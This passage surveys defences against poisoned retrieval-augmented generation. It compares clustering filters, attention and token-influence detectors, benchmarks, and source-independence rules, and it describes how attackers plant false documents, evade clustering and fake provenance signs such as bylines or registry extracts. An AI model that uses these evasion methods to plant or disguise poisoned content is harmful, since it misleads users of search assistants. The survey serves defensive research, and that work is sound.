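An attacker who writes several texts for one question usually produces them by the same method, so their vectors lie close together. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes a defence that uses this pattern. It splits the retrieved documents into two groups with k-means, which assigns each document to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats. It then filters out any dense group as suspicious. The generator answers from the remaining documents and its own knowledge.

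Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, let the number of groups vary. Their system retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and gives each group of at least three documents a score:

S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) · 1 / (σ + ε)

Here q is the question's vector, μ is the centre of the group, n is its size, σ is the average distance of its members from the centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Large, compact groups close to the question score highest, and GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring group. It keeps everything only if no group has three members.

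With five planted documents per question, GuardRAG removed 95–100% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG's black-box version, along with 3–10% of the genuine documents. The attack then succeeded on an average of 1–8% of questions across six generators, depending on the question set. Against the white-box version, GuardRAG did worst on MS MARCO, where it removed 87% of the planted texts and attacks succeeded on 16% of questions.

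Jiao and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew how the defence worked. The first split the five passages into groups of three and two that differed in meaning, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. Since it deletes only one group, it must nearly always have grouped all five together despite these differences. The second attacker wrote 15 passages and used feedback from the defence to pick five that were less alike but still easy to retrieve. GuardRAG removed only 72% of these, and attacks succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence. An attacker with only two passages might not need such effort, because GuardRAG never deletes a group of two.

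Genuine documents can also closely resemble one another. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to search results that contained no planted documents, GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the genuine documents, up from 11.4%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If three local histories gave similar accounts of Tarnwick's founding in 1987 and one planted page gave the year as 1974, GuardRAG could delete the histories and keep the planted page, whereas a majority vote would choose 1987.

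### Conflicts in meaning

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to save genuine documents by deleting a document only when two filters agree. The first filter looks for tight groups of documents, as TrustRAG does. For the second, a language model outlines the people, places and things in each document, the relations between them, and the document's purpose. The model then compares that outline with those of ten genuine documents, which the researchers chose by hand for each question set. The idea is that a false claim often has few connections to the rest of its page. A final step checks each remaining document against the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge.

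The table shows results averaged over five models and three question sets. The middle columns show how often PoisonedRAG succeeded at two poisoning rates.

| Defence | 20% poisoned | 100% poisoned | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% | 75% |
| TrustRAG | 12% | 3% | 82% |
| SeCon-RAG | 9% | 3% | 87% |

Both defences let more attacks through at the lower rate, probably because a lone planted text has no group to give it away.

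The final step seems to provide most of the protection under heavy poisoning. In a test with Mistral-12B on fully poisoned HotpotQA questions, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the whole system, 25% without the two filters and 56% without the final step. When every document is planted, the documents all fit the question and each other, so only the model's own knowledge can contradict them.

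The outline filter is also weak against AuthChain's planted documents, which cover every person, place and relationship in the question and so should produce well-connected outlines. Si and colleagues' main tests used PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, neither of which is designed to evade the filters.

### Withholding one document at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure how much the answer depends on each document. The generator answers once with all five documents and then five more times, each time with a different document missing. Each document i gets the score

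Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that document, ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is missing, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. The system deletes the document with the highest score and answers again.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can flag a genuine document because it contains a unique fact. If the archive's page is the only one that dates Tarnwick, withholding it changes the answer from 1987 to "I don't know", so the page gets the highest score even when there is no attacker. They also acknowledge that the method fails when two planted documents agree, because withholding either one leaves the other to produce the same answer.

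Evidence from Dahal and Xiong suggests that such spare copies are common in PoisonedRAG attacks. They took cases where Llama-3-8B's output contained the attacker's answer and tested each planted passage without the others. With five planted per question, at least one passage alone was enough to produce that answer in all 96 HotpotQA cases and 91 of 92 Natural Questions cases. With one planted, it was enough without any genuine documents in 57 of 60 HotpotQA cases and 60 of 64 Natural Questions cases. They also wrote passages meant to work only in combination with genuine evidence. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only seven of those needed both the planted and the genuine text.

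In Kumar and colleagues' own tests, no attack succeeded against RAGuard, but the attacks were weak, succeeding on only 3–10% of questions against an undefended embedding retriever. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions that could be attacked, so even the highest rate means at most 19 successes. The planted texts were a language model's rewrites of genuine passages. Kumar and colleagues did not test RAGuard against several planted documents, an attacker who knew the defence, or the PoisonedRAG attack. For each search that returns five documents, RAGuard must also generate six answers before the final one.

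### Signals inside the generator

Ren and colleagues, who found that models are more confident when their documents are poisoned, built a detector called D-SCAN that reads the model's attention instead. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. D-SCAN adds up the attention each document receives, adjusts for length and turns the totals into shares w₁ to w₅. It then calculates their entropy, which is high when the shares are even:

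H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

The entropy is 1.61 if five documents have equal shares, and 0.78 if one has a share of 0.8 and the others have 0.05 each. In their tests, Ren and colleagues found that planted documents lowered the entropy, so they trained a simple classifier on entropy and related measures.

When two of the five documents were planted using the PoisonedRAG method, D-SCAN ranked a poisoned search above a clean one 93% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 83% on HotpotQA and 91% on MuSiQue. It still worked when the model resisted the false answer. These figures are based on ten sampled answers per question. With only one, they fall to 87%, 80% and 88%. Simply asking Qwen2.5-7B to spot the poisoning scored 85%, 79% and 85%, but the larger Qwen3-30B did little better than chance.

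The questions in these tests need facts from several pages, so a clean search spreads the model's attention across them. A clean search about Tarnwick returns one useful page, which the model would probably concentrate on. An attacker who filled all five places might restore an even spread. Ren and colleagues didn't test either case, or an attacker who deliberately tried to spread attention.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards an answer. Their detector, TRACE, gives each token in a document an influence score:

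Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here xᵢ is the token's vector, x is the whole text and y is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. The score measures how much a tiny change to the token would alter the chance that the model writes that phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase recurs across enough documents, TRACE tests its influence a second time and may raise an alert.

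At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught more than 90% of poisoned searches on nearly every model. At a stricter setting, false alarms fell to about 8%, but no single setting achieved both results. At the balanced setting, across three models, TRACE caught 88% of poisoned searches and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. It also picked out a word from the attacker's answer in 81% of poisoned searches, which could help investigators.

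Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean searches in which at least three documents supported the right answer. TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of those tests. The sample is small, but the result shows the same problem as GuardRAG's deletion of honest paraphrases.

These tests used only one attack, PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts. Chen and colleagues say TRACE isn't meant for a single planted document and may miss texts that phrase the false answer differently. The Tarnwick attacker could also imply the date through other details, as in Fact2Fiction, so that few pages contain the year 1974. TRACE and D-SCAN also need access to the generator's internals, which companies selling models as an online service don't usually provide.

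### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

These papers' figures are hard to compare because each paper used its own選 selection of attacks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen wrong answer. The other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when the question contains a trigger phrase. The benchmark used 100 questions per question set for each type of attack, and GPT-4o-mini both generated and judged the answers.

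The table gives the Natural Questions results for three of the attacks that aim for a wrong answer.

| Defence | Correct under PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds | Planted commands succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Rewording the question | 25% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 89% | 94% |
| Vector-length filter | 27% | 61% | 89% | 94% |
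| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 62% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 69% | 42% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The two simple filters did almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that genuine documents vary too much for one cut-off on fluency or vector length to separate them from planted ones. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks that cause refusals, cutting one attack's success rate from 87% to at most 1%.

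TrustRAG clearly has the lowest attack success rate, but its logs show that it often deleted every retrieved document, even when all of them were genuine. Its accuracy varied little across the seven attacks that aim for a wrong answer, at 68–72% on Natural Questions and 56–61% on HotpotQA. Without an attack or a defence, the system had scored 82% and 92%. Accuracy this steady would be expected if the model often answered from memory, which wouldn't help with Tarnwick.

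Si and colleagues found TrustRAG more accurate than an undefended system on clean searches. Their undefended system was weaker, averaging 75% accuracy, so TrustRAG's reliance on the model's memory may have helped more often than it hurt.

Zhang and colleagues also added correct texts to the collection. With five per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Nobody could copy this defence directly, because a language model wrote the texts from the known answers and each one began with the question. TrustRAG lost even more accuracy on these enlarged collections, presumably because correct texts made this way are as similar to each other as planted ones are. None of the 13 attacks adapts to the defence it faces, so the table probably overstates how well the better defences work.

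### What a lower attack success rate can hide

A defence can block some false answers while causing others, and the overall attack success rate shows only the difference:

net reduction = prevented − introduced

Dahal and Xiong planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and used string matching to count false answers. By that count, TrustRAG prevented 20 and introduced 20, for no net reduction. When they checked by hand, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. TrustRAG therefore helped overall, but it also caused some failures that a single rate would not show.

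The next table shows how many of 100 answers endorsed the attacker's claim according to a judge model. RobustRAG here means its keyword method.

| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 77 | 42 | 59 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 61 | 76 | 55 | 65 |
| RobustRAG | 34 | 58 | 20 | 47 |
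| TrustRAG | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching gave RobustRAG 42 and TrustRAG 46, which would have ranked RobustRAG slightly ahead. The judge's scores put TrustRAG well ahead.

The instruction to be cautious made results worse when there was one planted passage. Dai and colleagues had found that telling a model to check for false information made attacks much less successful, but they used different models and wording, so such an instruction needs testing on each system. It is also unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on clean searches, because its answers ran to a median of 171 words and the judge could not decide whether 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers were correct. Dahal and Xiong adapted all these defences to a common set-up, so their results may not exactly match those of the original versions.

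They also tested detectors that use only retrieval scores, each set to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean searches. Two of these detectors measured how uneven the scores were. The table shows how many attacks the detector based on the gap between scores caught, counting only attacks that succeeded according to string matching.

| Question set | One planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
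| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

A single planted page stands out because it matches the question much better than the genuine pages. When five planted pages fill the results, they all score about equally well, so none stands out. Detection also collapsed with Mistral-7B as the generator. No score-based or graph-based detector caught more than four of the 96 attacks, even when Dahal and Xiong allowed false alarms on 20% of clean HotpotQA searches.

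Cluster detectors have the opposite weakness, since they need several planted pages to find a group. A system could run both kinds, but it would raise more false alarms. Dahal and Xiong tested only one and five planted passages per question, so it isn't clear whether an attacker who planted two or three could evade both.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector can flag more genuine documents than planted ones, because there are usually far more genuine documents. If 1 in 1,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 is planted, a detector that catches 90% of planted documents would flag 90 of them, along with about 999 genuine documents.

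| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 90 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 999 |

The detector flags about 11 genuine documents for each planted one. In general,

genuine documents flagged per planted one = (1 − π)f / (πd)

where π is the share of documents that are planted, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. To flag only one genuine document per planted one here, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

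The detectors in this section are far from that. If 1 search in 1,000 were poisoned, TRACE at its balanced setting would raise about 149 false alarms for each attack it caught. Chen and colleagues recognise this and recommend TRACE for a first screening, not for blocking answers by itself. Published tests rarely show this problem because they contain so many attacks. In Ren and colleagues' test, half of the searches were poisoned. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag 90 planted documents for each genuine one.

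Requiring two detectors to flag a document can help a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. Two detectors with the rates in the example would both flag 81 of the 100 planted documents and only about 10 genuine ones. But detectors that both react to agreement among documents tend to flag the same genuine ones, so the second adds much less.

The share of planted documents also varies from question to question, and the system can't identify in advance which questions an attacker has targeted. A threshold that suits ordinary searches may therefore be too strict to catch the attack.

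The harm from a false alarm also varies. Deleting one of six pages that give 1987 does almost no harm, while deleting the archive's page removes the only true answer. A system can reduce that harm by searching again or asking a person when a page is flagged, and deleting the page only if other evidence supports it.

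## Defences that trace sources or search for independent evidence

A system that has retrieved several agreeing pages can try to trace where they came from and count those that share an origin as roughly one source. It can also search for a document that the attacker did not write.

### Counting by origin

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, sets out the arithmetic for the first approach. A language model reads each source separately and records what it supports. The system turns each record into a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that record would be if the claim were true than if it were false. It then sorts the sources into blocks that share an upstream origin, such as the same author or the same line of copied documents, and shrinks each block's total:

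log-odds of the claim = log-odds before + Σⱼ κⱼ Σᵢ ℓᵢ, where κⱼ = 1 / (1 + ρ(nⱼ − 1))

Here ℓᵢ is the ratio for source i in block j, nⱼ is the number of sources in the block, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This applies the effective-number formula separately to each block.

Suppose four planted pages date Tarnwick Instruments to 1974, the archive's page gives 1987, and all five pages would carry equal weight on their own. If the system puts the planted pages in one block and sets ρ to 0.8, κ is about 0.29 and the four count as 1.18 pages. This removes most of the attacker's lead. With ρ at 1 they count as one page, so the discount can at best produce a tie. To choose 1987, the system must also treat the archive as more reliable than an unknown website.

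Wu proposes fitting ρ to past cases with known answers. The fitted value could be well below 1 because honest pages by one author make partly separate mistakes, whereas planted pages are designed to be wrong together. At a ρ of 0.3, the four pages would count as 2.1 and outweigh the archive. Wu says that the blocking rule is untested and leaves open whether it justifies the extra work over a single discount for all sources. The system Wu did measure used a weighted vote with weights set by hand.

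*ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into single factual statements and merges those that mean the same thing and agree on names and details, so that repetition doesn't count as corroboration. Four planted statements giving the date as 1974 would become one entry, but so would three honest, independent statements giving it as 1987. Planted statements that support 1974 indirectly, for example by describing a tenth anniversary in 1984, would remain separate entries.

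### What wrong groups cost

Grouping can fail in two directions. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured both failures in four small open models. They showed the models the same 160 words of real text, as either one record or four, and recorded how strongly each model preferred the answer the text supported.

Splitting one source into four records raised that preference by 10–33 percentage points, and merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9–32 points. Some of the effect came from the extra labels and separators that come with four records. When both versions had the same number of slots and the same length, the differences shrank to 1–13 points.

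Merging several planted pages does not reduce their influence to that of one short page either. When the researchers put four passages from one source into a single record, the preference was 3–30 points higher than with the first passage alone. The extra passages added detail, which is normally worth keeping.

They also wrote four records in different genres from a single marketing brief for an invented product. Showing these as four records instead of one raised the preference by 10–27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Filters that compare exact text or overlapping runs of words missed every group. A sentence-embedding filter found them all, but the records came from fixed templates. A real attacker can choose wording that such a filter would treat as unrelated.

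### Signs of origin and how to fake them

A deployed system would have to build its groups from whatever it can see about each page.

| Sign | What suggests a shared origin | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Author | One byline or account on several pages | Invent a byline and open an account for each page |
| Publisher | One site, or several sites with one owner | Use several open platforms, or hack reputable sites |
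| Citation chain | Pages that cite each other or a common source | Leave out citations, or invent a different source for each page |
| Date | Pages that appeared close together | Spread out publication, or put an earlier date on a page |
| Registry number | One official identifier on several documents | Quote a real number that belongs to something else |

Most of these signs are cheap to fake. The $14 marketing service described earlier spread its posts over several sites, which would defeat grouping by publisher. Grouping by date might have caught the posts, since they appeared within half an hour, but a seller could easily wait a few days between posts.

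As with records of origin, a match between two pages is more informative than a difference, because an attacker usually wants planted pages to look separate. But an attacker sometimes benefits from a match. If a planted page cites the archive's history as its source, the system could put it in the archive's group. If the system keeps only the earliest page in each group, a false date would let the planted page replace the genuine one. Shao and colleagues list this among the problems still to be studied, since a rule that keeps the earliest report gives a source's whole vote to whichever report comes first.

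The origins of evidence also disappear when one AI agent passes a summary to another. Hu and colleagues suggest that each summary record which fragments support its conclusion and which connections the agent added. A later agent could then see when two matching conclusions depend on the same guess, and if that guess proved wrong, the system could find every conclusion that needs correcting.

### Telling a model to count each source once

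A model may know that two reports share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine, where registry numbers help show which papers report the same clinical trial. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main paper on a trial called STRIVE. The two papers available next were a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial, ARISE.

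GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of the two papers came from an independent trial ten times out of ten. But when asked in separate calls to combine the evidence, it wrongly marked the second STRIVE paper as independent support five times out of five. The same happened with two other treatments. In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues showed the model the study identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial. The error fell from four times out of five to none in each case, and the model still counted the independent trial. Results for the four smaller models were mixed.

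In October 2026, Shao and colleagues tested a seemingly easy fix, an instruction to count each source once, on problems with exactly known answers. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time. They varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the reports erred independently even though they carried the same source's name, and at δ = 1, they were always right or wrong together.

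The prompt gave the models all these numbers, so each problem had one correct probability that a program could calculate. The models answered once without special instructions and again after being told to use only the earliest report from each source.

The table shows probabilities from the study's own model for the case where yes and no were equally likely at the start and all six reports were "yes".

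| δ | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Correct probability of yes | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

At δ = 0 and without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 of 744 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744. With the instruction, both models followed the rule in every problem and discarded four of the six reports, although all six carried new information. As a result, their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Even the correct probabilities have an average squared error of 0.133 when compared with the true yes or no, so the instruction increased the total error by about a third.

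The instruction could lower or raise a weaker model's error. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 at δ = 0 and lowered it by the same amount at δ = 1. GPT-6 Luna's error fell by 0.014 at δ = 0, although the model matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems. Its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them in the right direction.

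A softer note told the models that copies add nothing and that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose, and warned them against counting too much or too little. It did almost no harm, raising error by at most 0.0002 for any of the four models. But at δ = 1 it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.003, much less than the strict instruction did.

Four planted pages from one attacker resemble the bottom row of the table, where counting them as one piece of evidence is exactly right. Three investigations that a newspaper carried out separately may be closer to the top row. The models in this study were told how dependent the sources were. With exact figures, Opus and Sol matched the full calculation in all 998 problems, but when the researchers described the dependence only in words, they matched it in 319 and 435 respectively. A system reading web pages would have neither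 the figures nor a reliable description, and it might not have the correct source labels that the study always provided.

### Searching for the record that would settle it

Grouping can weaken the case for a false answer, but it can't supply a true one that the search never found. *Socrates-RAG* describes a system that searches again, for something more specific than the user's question. It works in four steps:

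1. It lists the rival answers and what would have to be true for each.
2. It picks one unresolved premise that would separate them, and writes a query for it using distinctive names, file numbers or rules from the documents.
3. It adds the results to its evidence, and may search once more using what it has just learned.
4. It decides whether the evidence now supports a single answer, and otherwise replies that it cannot determine one.

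Software then checks the answer before the system releases it. The cited pages must include a controlling record, meaning a final official document that ties the answer to the person or thing in question. Alternatively, they can include an official document that points to such a record, along with the record itself. If they include neither, the system abstains.

For Tarnwick, the premise might be the date on the firm's registration papers. A search for those papers should favour the archive's page over planted pages written to match "When was Tarnwick founded?" The researchers prove a simple version of this. If the decisive record is among the top results for the new query and every planted copy scores lower, adding more copies can't push the record out of those results. The proof no longer applies if the attacker predicts the new query and writes pages for it.

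They tested the system on 48 invented cases about people, archives and storage vaults, so that no model could answer from memory. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that gave the same false answer. The official record was in the collection, but the starting documents did not give the record's identifier. One record settled the question in half the cases, while in the rest the first record named an archive or a rule that the system needed for a second search.

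The main comparison was with ordinary query expansion, in which the model writes useful search queries. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could search twice and received three documents per search. They shared an answering step and release rule. RobustRAG and TrustRAG, two defences that work on a fixed set of documents, received only the starting documents.

| System | Correct, one step | Correct, two steps | Wrong answers | No answer |
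|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Query expansion | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 1 | 9 |
| RobustRAG | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 48 | 0 |
| TrustRAG | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 24 | 24 |

Socrates-RAG answered 45 cases correctly and query expansion 38. Socrates-RAG alone was right in eight cases and query expansion alone in one (p = 0.039). In seven of those eight cases, Socrates-RAG searched for the archive or rule named in the first record, while query expansion kept using broad terms and retrieved more planted pages. In the one case that only query expansion got right, Socrates-RAG had searched for the same premise twice.

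The two fixed-set defences could hardly have done better, because the true answer was not in the documents they received and the model could not know it. Their failures show the limit of any defence that never searches again, but not how these two compare with other fixed-set defences.

Query expansion did almost as well as Socrates-RAG in two smaller sets of 12 cases used during development, despite having little direction. It solved 11 cases in each set, while Socrates-RAG solved 12 and 11. The starting documents in these sets revealed either the exact file numbers or the type of official source. A capable model can often work out what to look for without the extra structure of Socrates-RAG, so that structure mainly helps when the second search depends on the first result.

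Socrates-RAG also generated 84% more text than the other system and took about 25 seconds per case instead of 16, although both made 144 model calls.

It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain on the web. The researchers built the cases from templates, used a simple word-matching search and tested one model. In every case, a decisive record could be found within two searches, and the researchers didn't estimate how often this happens with real questions. The provisional notice may also have given the system a clue that a final record existed. If all the pages about Tarnwick simply gave 1974, the system would have no rival answers to distinguish between and less reason to keep searching.

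The release rule is the most obvious target for an attacker. It identifies a controlling record from the text of the cited pages, and the planted pages in the test were not designed to exploit it. An attacker who knew the rule could plant a page that looked like a final registry extract, which might cause the system to stop searching.

### Requiring independent support

Current definitions of sufficient evidence would accept four pages from one attacker. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* defines the task as deciding whether the passages contain the information needed to derive a complete answer, including any intermediate facts. This definition does not depend on where the passages came from. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), which describes a way of organising search results for AI, leaves a test for independent evidence to future work.

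A stricter definition could count evidence roots. Let r(A) be the number of separate roots that support answer A. The evidence would be sufficient for A if

r(A) ≥ 2, and r(A) > r(B) for every rival answer B

The system then needs a rule for which roots are separate. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give one for AI agents with long-term memory. Two items u and v count as independent only if

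Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Two items corroborate each other only if each traces back to at least one source that the system's policy recognises and they have no such source in common. A page of unknown origin therefore can't corroborate anything. This rule would block a batch of anonymous pages about Tarnwick, but it would also block a great many honest pages.

In 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote by hand, a release gate built on such records blocked all 19 unsupported statements and passed all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsupported statements. The software did not trace origins through a full graph, so the test shows that the code follows its rules but leaves open whether a system could find the origins of an ordinary web page.

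The stricter definition would also reject many correct answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed Yuanbao's own correctness check. Of these, 85 cited sources that were not independent, 23 had no valid citation for a central claim, and four relied on a single source. If Yuanbao had required two independent sources, these 112 answers (44%) would have failed as written. It could have fixed some of them by searching again or by citing other pages it had already found.

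Training can help a model meet the requirement more often. Zhao and colleagues trained a small grader to check citations, independence and the handling of conflicts, then used its scores to train a model that writes answers from fixed search results. The share of answers that passed the independence test, as scored by a separate judge model, rose from 31% to 62%. But if all the support for an answer comes from one original source, no honest answer can pass. Such training could therefore teach a model to present reprints as separate sources, a risk that Zhao and colleagues recognise.

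Tarnwick is one of those questions, because the archive's page is the only genuine source for 1987. The assistant would therefore abstain whether or not anyone had planted a page. If the system correctly traced a group of planted pages to one root, that group would fail the check too. The assistant would avoid the false answer but still not give the user the true one.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The invented system described earlier answered 486 of its 1,000 questions from clean, sufficient evidence and 95 from planted evidence. Suppose a third of the clean answers depended on a single genuine source, and the new rule stopped 80% of the answers based on planted evidence. The system would lose 162 right answers and prevent 76 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false answer does at least 2.1 times as much harm as a missing one. If attackers targeted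 one question in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the system would lose about 240 right answers for each false one it prevented.

A system could reduce the burden by requiring two roots only where a false answer would do serious harm, such as for medical advice or payment details. It could also accept one root if it is a recognised official record, as the release rule in *Socrates-RAG* does. The system should then fetch the record directly from the registry that holds it, because a planted page can contain a convincing copy.

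For everyday questions, the system could answer and state how many separate sources it found. A user would read that Tarnwick was founded in 1987, according to one source, a local archive. If the attack had removed that page from the results, and the system had correctly grouped the planted pages as one source, the user would read that the date was 1974, according to one website of unknown origin.
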